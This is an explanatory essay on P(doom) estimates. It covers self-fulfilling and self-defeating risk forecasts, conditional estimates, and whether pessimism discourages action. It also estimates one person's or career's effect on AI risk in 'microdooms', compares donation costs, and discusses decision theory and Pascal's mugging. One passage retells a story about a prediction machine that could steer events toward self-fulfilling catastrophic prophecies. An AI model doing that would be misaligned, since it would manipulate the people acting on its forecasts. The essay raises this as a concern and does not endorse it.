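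In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani examined whether a public economic forecast can be correct when people react to it, in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon examined the same question for elections that year, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. A published poll may lead some voters to switch to the candidate who is ahead and others to the one who is behind. All three concluded that a correct public forecast is still possible if the forecaster knows how people will react and their reaction changes smoothly with the forecast.

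The same reasoning applies to P(doom). Let p be the risk that a forecaster announces, and r(p) the true risk once people have reacted to the announcement. The forecast is correct only if r(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Suppose that frightening forecasts make people take more care, so that:

r(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

| Announced risk | True risk after people react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
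| 60% | 30% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 45% | 37.5% |
| 40% | 40% |

If a risk is 60% when nobody is worried, and people respond to a forecast by reducing the risk by half the announced figure, then announcing 60% lowers the risk to 30%. A forecaster who anticipates this and announces 30% worries people less, which leaves the risk at 45%. Only a forecast of 40% matches the risk that results from it. This is the solution to p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives 1.5p = 0.6 and p = 0.4.

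A smooth reaction always has at least one fixed point. The reason is visible on a graph with the announced risk on the horizontal axis, the true risk on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The true risk can't be below the diagonal when the announced risk is 0%, or above it when the announced risk is 100%. An unbroken curve from one side of the graph to the other must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does is a fixed point.

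If the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a government will act only if the announced risk is above 30%, and that acting cuts the true risk from 50% to 10%. Announcing 30% or less leaves the risk at 50%, and announcing more than 30% lowers it to 10%, so any number the forecaster announces will be wrong.

An accurate forecast doesn't always have the best results either. In the table, announcing 60% leaves people safer than announcing 40%, though critics could later say the forecaster had exaggerated the danger by a factor of two. By the same formula, announcing 100% would cut the risk to 10%, but the formula assumes that people believe whatever they hear. They would probably stop believing a forecaster they had caught exaggerating, and then even an honest warning might have no effect.

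Most people who state a P(doom) can ignore this problem, because few others will act on their estimate. It is more serious for a survey of thousands of researchers or a statement by the head of a large AI company.

### When low and high forecasts both come true

Some situations have more than one correct forecast. Suppose two countries are deciding whether to race to build superintelligence, and each will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both hold back and 70% if they race.

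Suppose both governments trust the same forecaster, and they race if the announced risk is 40% or higher and hold back otherwise. If the forecaster announces 10%, each government expects the other to hold back, so both do, and the risk is 10%. If the forecaster announces 70%, each expects the other to race, so both race, and the risk is 70%. Either forecast is accurate if announced, and no other forecast would be.

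The LessWrong post warns of a real version of this. When leaders of companies or countries say they don't expect their rivals to slow down, listeners may conclude that these leaders don't intend to slow down either, so each side's pessimism gives the other a reason to race.

But the author also worried about people who call their P(doom) low because they expect humanity to be careful. If others hear the low number and stop being careful, the number will turn out to be too low. Rival governments that take it as a prediction of restraint may feel able to hold back, while members of the public who take it as a statement about the technology may decide that nobody needs to. Forecasters who want to know what effect their announcement will have must therefore consider how people will interpret it.

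Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored the problem in a 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. In the story, a company builds a machine that predicts the future, and people start to act on its predictions. Its makers begin to worry that it will produce self-fulfilling prophecies. Training a machine only for accuracy does not favor good prophecies over bad ones, as long as both come true. In the example of the two countries, such a machine would do equally well by announcing 70% and starting a race or by announcing 10% and preventing one.

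A human forecaster can care which forecast comes true. But announcing 10% to make it true is risky, because it works only if both governments believe it. If only one does, its country holds back while the other races ahead, and the country that held back may be less willing to trust the next reassurance.

### Giving a separate estimate for each action

Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by stating the risk under each course of action. In the example of the two countries, they would say the risk is 10% if both hold back and 70% if they race. The announcement may change what the governments do, but both estimates can still be correct. Conditional estimates also work for the government that acts only when the announced risk is above 30%. No single number was correct in that case, but "50% if you do nothing and 10% if you act" is correct whatever the government decides.

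The post suggests something similar for climate change, where a statement such as "there's a 50% chance that the temperature will rise by 2 degrees this century" should begin with "if we keep going down this path". Adding the condition is an improvement, but people who hear only the risk on the present path still don't know how much safer they would be on a different one. A forecaster who wants to avoid fatalism should give an estimate for the present path and at least one for an alternative.

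Anyone who needs a forecast still has to estimate the probability of each course of action. Conditional estimates can also fail to end the race between the two governments. Both may already know that holding back together is safer than racing, but each needs to know whether the other will hold back, and conditional estimates don't provide that information. Inspections and public promises can help with this more than a better risk estimate could.

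Publishing even a conditional estimate can change the risk it describes. If experts announce that the risk under a treaty is only 10%, governments may sign one and then neglect to enforce it, which would raise the risk under the treaty to 25%. Experts can reduce this problem by describing the action in more detail. People's reactions are less likely to make an estimate wrong if it is for "a treaty with regular inspections" than if it is for "a treaty".

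### Pessimism and effort

The participant who rejected the Zimbabwe example gave a general answer to the charge of fatalism. He said his P(doom) already accounted for the small difference he could make. He compared the demand to think otherwise to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have so much to gain if God exists. People can't adopt a belief just because it would be useful.

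The author agreed that people can't choose their beliefs directly, but pointed out that they can change what it is reasonable to believe by choosing what to do. A student who expects to fail an exam can't decide to expect a pass, but can decide to study every evening and will then have a good reason to be more optimistic. A belief that already accounts for one's own influence is only as accurate as the guess about one's own effort. If the student's low estimate of their chance of passing assumes they won't study, it is a poor reason not to study.

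Another participant argued that a person can expect to fail and still try hard to succeed. He imagined captaining a high-school football team in an exhibition game against top professionals. The captain should expect to lose, but should still try as hard as possible to win and look for unusual tactics that might work. In the participant's view, good leaders are brutally honest about how likely a plan is to succeed and keep looking for a better one. He called himself a pessimist about AI and said he was working energetically to make things better.

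This fits the expected utility formula, in which how much effort changes the chance of success matters more than how high that chance is. A captain whose team has a 99% chance of winning whatever it does has less reason to try than one whose team can raise its chance from 1% to 5%.

The reply is weaker because the captain also has to speak to the rest of the team. If the captain announces that they have a 1% chance, some players may stop running, and the chance will fall to zero. The participant accepted that most people confuse a forecast with a lack of commitment, and that stating forecasts may therefore be bad public messaging. He thought people should criticise the confusion instead of giving in to it, while the author preferred to avoid the confusion. In the divorce example, the husband could ask his wife whether she also wants to stay married. If she says yes, they have made a decision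 together without either of them estimating how likely that decision was.

The author's advice suits a couple, because both partners can answer and trust each other's answers. Rival governments and companies don't have that trust, and anyone planning for one of them to break its word needs to know how likely that is.

### Whether the figures discourage action

The charge of fatalism is partly a claim about how people react to P(doom) figures, but the direct evidence consists mostly of people describing their own reactions. One participant in the 2026 discussion reached a fatalistic conclusion, which he found freeing. He argued that if an AI catastrophe is likely, it will probably come from powerful systems that companies use internally, out of public view, and very few people will have any control over it. He concluded that hardly anyone should care whether AI kills us all, because worrying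 is unpleasant and would achieve nothing.

His modern version of the Idle Argument required both a high P(doom) and the assumption that almost nobody could do anything useful. If he had kept the same P(doom) but believed that public pressure could force companies to be more open, he would have had a strong reason to care.

A forecaster in the same discussion reacted very differently. When his P(doom) rose from 70% to 80%, he thought harder about whether he was doing the most helpful things he could. When it fell from 80% to 60%, he became more confident that his work could succeed. Neither change made him want to give up. He suspected that the number made no difference to what he ought to do, as long as it was too high for him to leave the problem to other people.

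Many of the people with the highest estimates are among the most active. Daniel Kokotajlo helped to write AI 2040 and testified to the Senate, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote their book to persuade people not to build superintelligence. So a high P(doom) doesn't have to make people passive. But we can't infer from these examples how often it does, because people who gave up would be less likely to write books, testify or appear on a list of public estimates.

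Elections provide better evidence. *Projecting Confidence* (2020), by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, reports experiments in which forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain about the result and less likely to vote. This supports the idea that a published probability can discourage action, but an election forecast does so mainly by convincing people that the result is settled. A P(doom) of 99% or 0.1% might do the same, while 30% leaves the outcome uncertain.

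Research on health campaigns may be more relevant to frightening numbers. In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Kim Witte and Mike Allen reviewed many studies of warnings about dangers such as disease. Strong warnings changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could do something effective about the danger. People who heard a strong warning without this reassurance were more likely to become defensive, for example by denying the danger or avoiding the subject.

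These results may not carry over fully to AI, because people can stop smoking on their own but an international treaty requires cooperation. They do suggest that P(doom) figures are most likely to discourage people when nobody mentions what would lower them. People who hear only Kokotajlo's 70–80% estimate learn that they are in great danger, but also hearing his estimate of roughly 15% under an international slowdown would give them a reason to ask their government for one.

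## Whether one person's efforts move the probability

A citizen who writes to their government asking for an AI agreement will almost certainly not be the reason it signs one. In the 2026 LessWrong discussion, one participant used this point to argue that hardly anyone needs to separate P(doom) given inaction from P(doom) over all future actions. The participant guessed that P(doom) differs by less than 0.01 percentage points between their best and worst future choices. Someone replied that the distinction matters for many people because many think international action would substantially lower the odds of doom. The participant agreed that it would, but answered that the probability of such action would be almost the same whether they did their utmost to cause it or to prevent it.

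These claims are compatible because they are about different people's choices. If governments sign an agreement, the risk may fall a great deal. If one person campaigns for it, the chance that governments sign rises very slightly. When a person can affect the risk only by making an agreement more likely, their marginal effect is:

reduction in P(D) = increase in P(agreement) × risk the agreement removes

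Suppose an agreement would remove 20 percentage points of risk, and one campaigner has a 1-in-100,000 chance of tipping the decision. On average, the campaigner removes 0.0002 percentage points of risk, or two chances in a million. Some people who work on existential risk call a one-in-a-million reduction a microdoom, so this is 2 microdooms. With 8.3 billion people alive today, that is about 16,600 expected lives saved. This figure is an average, since the campaigner will almost certainly save nobody but has a very small chance of saving everybody.

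The participant's limit of 0.01 percentage points, which equals 100 microdooms or 830,000 expected lives, is much larger than this. To reach it through the same agreement, someone would need a 1-in-2,000 chance of tipping the decision, which few people have.

The participant is right that such effects don't matter for a forecast. Someone who puts P(doom) at 20% can keep that estimate whatever they decide to do with their life, because nobody can tell 20% from 19.99%. But the effects can matter a lot for a decision, because the expected utility formula multiplies the change in risk by the loss from a catastrophe, so a reduction too small to appear in anyone's P(doom) can still be the most good a person can do.

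Only a limited number of people can have an effect that large. If ten thousand people each lowered P(doom) by 0.01 percentage points, together they would lower it by 100 points, from 100% to zero. If everyone's combined efforts can lower it by only 20 points, at most 2,000 people can average 0.01 points each.

This arithmetic assumes that people's contributions add up, and some don't. If an agreement would remove 20 points of risk but needs both the American and the Chinese president, each has a marginal effect of 20 points, because either can prevent it by refusing. Adding those effects gives 40 points, twice what the agreement removes. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) suggests scaling estimates down in proportion to the number of people an achievement needs. This roughly approximates the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result among contributors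 so that their shares add up to the whole. It stops a funder from paying several times for the same reduction in risk. But a president deciding whether to sign should still use the full 20 points, because refusing would forgo the whole reduction.

### Estimates of what one career achieves

Several people have tried to estimate the effect of one career in AI safety. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses three simple models, all of which assume that the existential risk from AI is above 20%.

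| Assumption about the field | Microdooms per career |
|---|---|
| A field of 100,000 people would remove 20 points of risk, and each newcomer adds less than the one before | 49 |
| Growing from 350 people to 10,000 would remove 10 points, and each newcomer adds the same amount | 10 |
| The existing 350 people remove 10 points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect | 31 for the median person, 286 on average |

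The results of these models depend mostly on the assumed 10 or 20 percentage points, which nobody has measured. The 286, for example, is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people. It is an average over people already in the field, and a newcomer will probably achieve less if others have taken the most promising projects.

The field has also grown. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 forum post by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, cites a count of about 1,100 people in September 2025. With that figure instead of 350, the model in the table's top row gives about 16 microdooms per newcomer instead of 49.

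The student tried to make the lowest reasonable estimate for someone graduating in 2029, and assumed that:

- The risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
- Each doubling of all the safety research ever done cuts the risk by 5% of its current level.
- The graduate has 3.6 years before AGI arrives and does as much in that time as an average researcher does in 1.7 years. The whole field will have done about 15,000 years' worth.
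- If the graduate did something else, other people would do 70% of the same work.

On these inputs, the career removes about 0.02 microdooms, which is a roughly 1 in 50 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, or about 150 expected lives saved among people alive today. The student also counted future generations, about 90 billion people in all, and concluded that the career does as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives in poor countries.

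Some of the inputs were wrong. The student attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, but one of its members pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Using 25% raises the result to about 0.6 microdooms. The student now stands by the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

The replacement figure of 70% is also a guess. The student's evidence was that applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold each year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. The student took this to mean that a newcomer is not fully replaceable. But it could equally mean that many capable people are competing for each position, which would make each of them easier to replace.

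These estimates for a single career range from 0.02 to 286 microdooms, a factor of more than 10,000. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a similarly wide range within one calculation, from one life saved per year of work to one life saved per five minutes. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2011 that people shouldn't take very uncertain estimates of this kind literally, and should adjust them towards what they would expect of a typical project. A reader of the microdoom models cited his argument and added that global health charities get much quicker and clearer feedback on whether their estimates are right.

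#### Which P(doom) to start from

The student's method assumes that research removes a fraction of the risk, so one person's effect is proportional to P(doom). The right P(doom) to use is the risk that will remain after everyone else has acted. Since one person changes the risk so little, this is almost exactly that person's overall estimate.

Starting from an estimate that assumes nobody acts would exaggerate one person's effect, because that estimate includes risk the person expects others to remove. If someone puts the risk at 60% given no safety work and 20% overall, using the 60% makes their own career look three times as valuable as it is.

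#### The chance of doing harm

None of these models allows for work that raises the risk. One critic of the student's post thought the only hard part of a career in AI safety was making sure its effect was positive, since even useless work takes attention away from better work. Another believed much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, and advised people not to enter the field until they could explain what had gone wrong and how they would avoid repeating it.

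The student suggested adding a 10% chance that safety work increases the risk by 10% per doubling, alongside a 90% chance that it lowers the risk by the same amount. This would reduce the expected benefit by only a fifth. The default settings in a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, are less favourable. They give a small AI project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 30% chance that any effect it does have is harmful. If the harms are as large as the benefits, the expected benefit is 60% lower than if every effect were good.

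### What a reduction in risk costs

Donors have tried to put a price on reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, the same amount that came up in the LessWrong exchange. That price can mean either the most the reduction is worth to them or the least they would have to pay for it. NunoSempere, for example, values a good pair of headphones at $6,000 or more but can buy a pair for less than $500. He suspects that confusing the two meanings has led people to overvalue projects meant to help the far future.

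| Price of 0.01 points | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| $5.4 million | What donors could pay if their whole budget had to bring existential risk down to zero |
| $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | What the AI safety community has spent, divided by the risk it may have removed |
| $100 million to $1 billion | One researcher's intuitions about which grants are worth making |
| $3 billion | A worldwide project employing 10 to 100 million people for decades to bring risk from 100% to zero |
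| $3.5 billion | 7 billion lives at $5,000 each |
| $20 billion | A deliberately cautious figure from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy |

NunoSempere calculated the $5.4 million and $3 billion figures as limits. A funder should be eager to pay less than the lower limit, and a project that costs more than the upper limit is probably very inefficient. The range for the AI safety community assumes that 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year, have together reduced the risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points.

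The other three figures come from a forum discussion, *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), where "EA" stands for effective altruism. The researcher who gave the range of $100 million to $1 billion was comfortable with the lower price but leaned against the higher one. A year later, they called these numbers off-the-cuff and saw more reasons to think reducing risk costs more.

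Open Philanthropy based its $20 billion figure on research into responding faster to new pathogens, not on AI. The organisation treated the figure as a minimum for the good its money could do, and thought work on AI was more cost-effective.

Whether a donation to AI safety saves more expected lives than one to global health depends on the assumed cost of reducing P(doom). If a reduction of 0.01 percentage points costs between $100 million and $1 billion, a $5,000 donation saves between 4 and 40 expected lives, counting only people alive today. Given to GiveWell's best charities, the same amount would save about one life. If the reduction costs $20 billion, the AI safety donation would save a fifth of an expected life.

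Even a very good case for government spending on AI safety doesn't settle this comparison. Charles Jones, for example, valued each life at $10 million, as American agencies do. A reader of the 2025 post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) objected that GiveWell's charities save lives for about one two-thousandth of that amount. The $10 million figure is a good guide to how much the American government should spend on protecting its citizens, but a donor who can give to anyone in the world needs to know what else the money could buy.

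### Who has more influence

Some people can change the probability by far more than a researcher or a donor can. The president in the last section's example thinks the risk is 20% if they propose a deal and 60% if they don't, a difference of 400,000 microdooms. Because this president's estimate depends so much on what they do, they need the separate estimates that the LessWrong participant considered useless for almost everyone.

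Other people may be able to influence a president or the head of an AI company indirectly. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley tells readers that they are at most about four degrees of separation from such people. He offers this as a reason to think that an ordinary reader's chance of averting doom is high enough to matter.

Someone connected to a leader is still unlikely to change the leader's mind. If each person in a chain of four links has a 10% chance of persuading the next, the argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of persuading the leader. If the leader then has a 10% chance of making the difference to whether governments sign an agreement, the person who started the chain has a 1-in-100,000 chance of making that difference. This is the chance behind the campaigner's 2 microdooms. If each of the four links had a 1% chance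 instead, the campaigner's effect would be 10,000 times smaller.

Having fewer steps between a person's effort and its effect helps a great deal, which is the best argument for talking to politicians directly. One of Thornley's readers claimed that a single conversation with a policymaker or a member of their staff does far more than almost anything else. The reader said that policymakers are fairly easy to reach, especially for educated people who might become donors, and that both American parties distrust large technology companies. These claims are based on the reader's own experience, and a politician who agrees to a meeting may still vote as before.

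#### When companies keep their best systems to themselves

The fatalistic participant from the last section expected hardly anyone to control the systems that companies use internally. He thought the futures in which AI is most dangerous tend to involve the most secrecy. If AI progress speeds up enough, fewer people will be able to affect the outcome, even if governments don't take over the companies.

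If this is right, an ordinary citizen's average effect is misleading, because they may have most of their influence in futures where AI is less dangerous and there is less harm to prevent. The campaigner's calculation has the same flaw if the agreement is most likely in the futures where it is least needed.

But secrecy leaves a larger share of the influence with the people who remain inside. An engineer who can report a dangerous experiment, or refuse to run it, might matter more when nobody outside knows about it. Outsiders can also act before the secrecy begins. A law that makes companies disclose how they use their most capable systems would let legislators and voters influence decisions they would otherwise never hear about. The participant's argument therefore supports acting early more than it supports doing nothing.

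### Counting the choices of people who reason alike

Another participant in the 2026 discussion had told people in person that it isn't sensible to talk about a probability that depends on one's own actions. Someone asked whether the participant really believed they could change the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of percent. The participant admitted that this was a pretty good reply, and could think of only one response, that their choices might be logically correlated with those of many other people.

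Two people who reason in the same way from the same information will tend to make the same decision, even if they never meet. Philosophers disagree about whether this should affect what either of them does:

- Causal decision theory tells people to count only what their own action brings about. A campaigner counts their own 2 microdooms, plus the effect of anyone they persuade to join.
- Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares described in 2017, tells people to choose as if they were deciding for everyone who makes the decision in the same way. If 1,000 people do, and each would remove 2 microdooms, the campaigner counts 2,000 microdooms, or 0.2 percentage points.

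Under either theory, the commuter from earlier sections can't blame her missing alarm for trains she missed because she was exhausted. Her exhaustion affects both the alarm and the train, but no other person is making the same choice. The theories differ only when a shared way of deciding connects two actions. A supporter of the functional theory in the discussion considered ignoring this connection a fallacy, since any group that can change the outcome consists of individuals asking whether they can make a difference.

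Counting other people's choices multiplies the sacrifice as well as the benefit. If 1,000 people each give up a year to remove 2 microdooms, together they give up 1,000 years and remove 2,000 microdooms, which is the same 2 per year that one person removes alone. So if contributions simply add up, an altruist who counts everyone's sacrifice should make the same decision under either theory.

The decision can change if an action works only when enough people join. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers and will adopt a safety rule if at least 800 threaten to resign. According to causal decision theory, a researcher who expects only 100 colleagues to join will achieve nothing by joining. But if all 1,000 are certain to reason alike, a researcher using functional decision theory should join, because the others will too and the company will adopt the rule.

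#### How common such correlation is

Real colleagues do not reason exactly alike. One participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that almost no two decision procedures in the physical world are logically correlated. Someone replied that people's ways of thinking are like related species. Most share an origin and have changed gradually, so closely related ones should still be similar. On this view, communication makes them more alike, much as some organisms exchange genes with others that aren't their descendants.

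The objector said this might have changed their mind, but still suspected that correlation falls exponentially as two decision procedures become more different. The benefit of acting together would have to be large enough to outweigh this. For example, if each relevant difference between two people halved the correlation, ten differences would reduce it to about a thousandth. A thousand people that different would together carry about as much weight in a decision as one exact copy of the person deciding.

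Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure how alike people's reasoning is, so relying on the 2,000 microdooms in the example would be unwise. Researchers at the same company can avoid the problem by talking to one another. If each promises to resign once 799 others have promised the same, they can reach the threshold without anyone guessing how similar they are. Causal decision theory supports making this promise, because it can bring about the result.

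### Voting and drops of water

The LessWrong post argues that people who ask "What can one vote do?" should consider how many others are deciding in a similar way. But voting can be worthwhile even if one person's choice isn't correlated with anyone else's. In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?*, Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin (2012) estimated that the average American voter had about a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If electing the better candidate was worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, an average vote for that candidate had an expected value of $500 to the country.

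The student's original estimate gives an AI safety researcher about the same chance of preventing a catastrophe as an average voter had of deciding a presidential election. The catastrophe would be far worse than a bad presidency, but the researcher has to give up years of other work, while voting takes an hour or so. Voters can also check their odds against polls and thousands of past elections, whereas the researcher's odds come from multiplying several guesses.

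Derek Parfit argued in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* that it is a mistake to ignore very small effects on very many people. He imagined ten thousand wounded, thirsty men in a desert and ten thousand donors who each have a pint of water. The donors can pour their water into a cart, and someone will drive it to the men and share the water equally. Each donor gives each man only an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, which he may not notice. If every donor decides for this reason that their pint makes no difference and keeps it, the men get nothing.

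The same mistake is possible with AI risk. If ten thousand people each ignored a chance to remove 10 microdooms (0.001 percentage points), they would together leave 10 percentage points of risk in place, even though none of them would have noticed a change in their own P(doom).

In Parfit's example, each donor's pint of water certainly helps a little, whereas most individual efforts against AI risk will have no effect on whether a catastrophe happens, and a few might decide it. Parfit thought people should also take small chances seriously when the stakes are high enough, so his view supports acting in both cases. But the value of one person's contribution still depends on how much others are giving. Another pint does no good once the men have had enough to drink, and the thousandth person to work on a safety problem may add much less than the tenth.

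### Whether the chance is too small to act on

A person who accepts every argument of this kind may seem open to exploitation. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward in return. Pascal doubts the promise. But he maximises expected utility, and the stranger can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh his doubt, so he hands over the wallet. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a new mugger who exploits Pascal's descendant by citing research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

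Critics of AI safety sometimes say its supporters are falling for the same trick. Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* summarises the usual defence: the mugger's promise has an astronomically small chance of being true, while the chance of reducing the risk from AI is more like 1%. Some defenders go further and say AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because P(doom) is high.

Thornley rejects this last argument. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a "1 in a bajillion" chance that he can do it, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. He adds that this can't be a Pascal's mugging, since the probability of hell is 50%. Thornley expects you to keep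 your wallet, because the 50% is no evidence that handing it over would help.

His argument applies equally to P(doom) given inaction, since a person might put the risk at 90% if nobody acts and still have almost no chance of changing it. The relevant number for the campaigner is the 2 microdooms.

Thornley's readers disagreed about whom he was answering. One thought that people who cite a high P(doom) are usually discussing what society or the US government should do, and assume that society could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley accepted the appeal to a high P(doom) in that case, because governments' chance of averting doom is not tiny. But he had mostly heard it used to reassure individuals who worried that choosing an AI safety career meant giving in to a Pascal's mugging. For them, he considered it "way too doubtful" to assume that a high P(doom) means a high chance of averting doom.

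#### Small chances that add up

Another reader argued that the worry disappears if many actions with tiny effects add up to a large effect. In a modified version of Thornley's story, the stranger can collect an enormous number of wallets, which together are certain to save everyone. Refusing each wallet because its chance of making a difference is too small would keep the wallets but send everyone to hell. Similarly, if 10,000 altruists would together greatly reduce P(doom) by working on AI safety, they should want the whole group to do so, even if none of them would do much alone.

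This reply depends on the chances being independent enough to add up. They aren't in Thornley's original story, because if the stranger is lying, any number of wallets will do no more good than one. Similarly, if no amount of human effort could make superintelligence safe or stop people from building it, all 10,000 careers would fail together. Anyone who relies on this reply therefore has to believe that the group has a reasonable chance of success. Many forecasters who expect an international slowdown to remove much of the risk believe this, though they have no past cases to confirm it.

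#### How small is too small

Lewis (2023) points out in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" that people routinely take precautions against dangers as unlikely as one in a million. He estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights. Each training session or pre-flight check reduces the chance of a crash by only a tiny amount, but most people admire pilots who prepare carefully for emergencies they will probably never face.

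By this standard, the campaigner's 2 microdooms and all the estimates in the table of careers are large enough to take seriously. The student's 0.02 microdooms is too small, though it is close to the chances that voters accept. Aviation is also a more favourable case. With millions of flights a year, airlines can see whether a precaution lowers the crash rate, and over enough flights it will almost certainly save someone. An AI catastrophe can happen only once, so nobody will be able to check the campaigner's 1-in-100,000 chance against a record.

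The probability needed to justify an action also depends on how much time and effort the action takes. One reader asked Thornley how high it would have to be to justify a whole career, rather than a small precaution like wearing a seatbelt. In his post, Thornley says only that an ordinary reader's chance is far higher than 1 in a bajillion, but a chance that high could still be too small to justify a weekend's work.

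People who distrust tiny probabilities can at least avoid multiplying them by huge numbers of future people. One reader of *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* used an estimate that 10³⁶ people could eventually live in the Milky Way, which makes each microdoom worth 10³⁰ lives. With stakes that large, almost any probability would justify almost any sacrifice, as in Pascal's wager. If we count only people alive today, the student's pessimistic estimate comes to 150 expected lives. Saving that many through GiveWell's charities, at $5,000 a life, would take about $750,000 in donations, or roughly $200,000 for each year of the career. A few highly paid people could donate that much, but most graduates could not.
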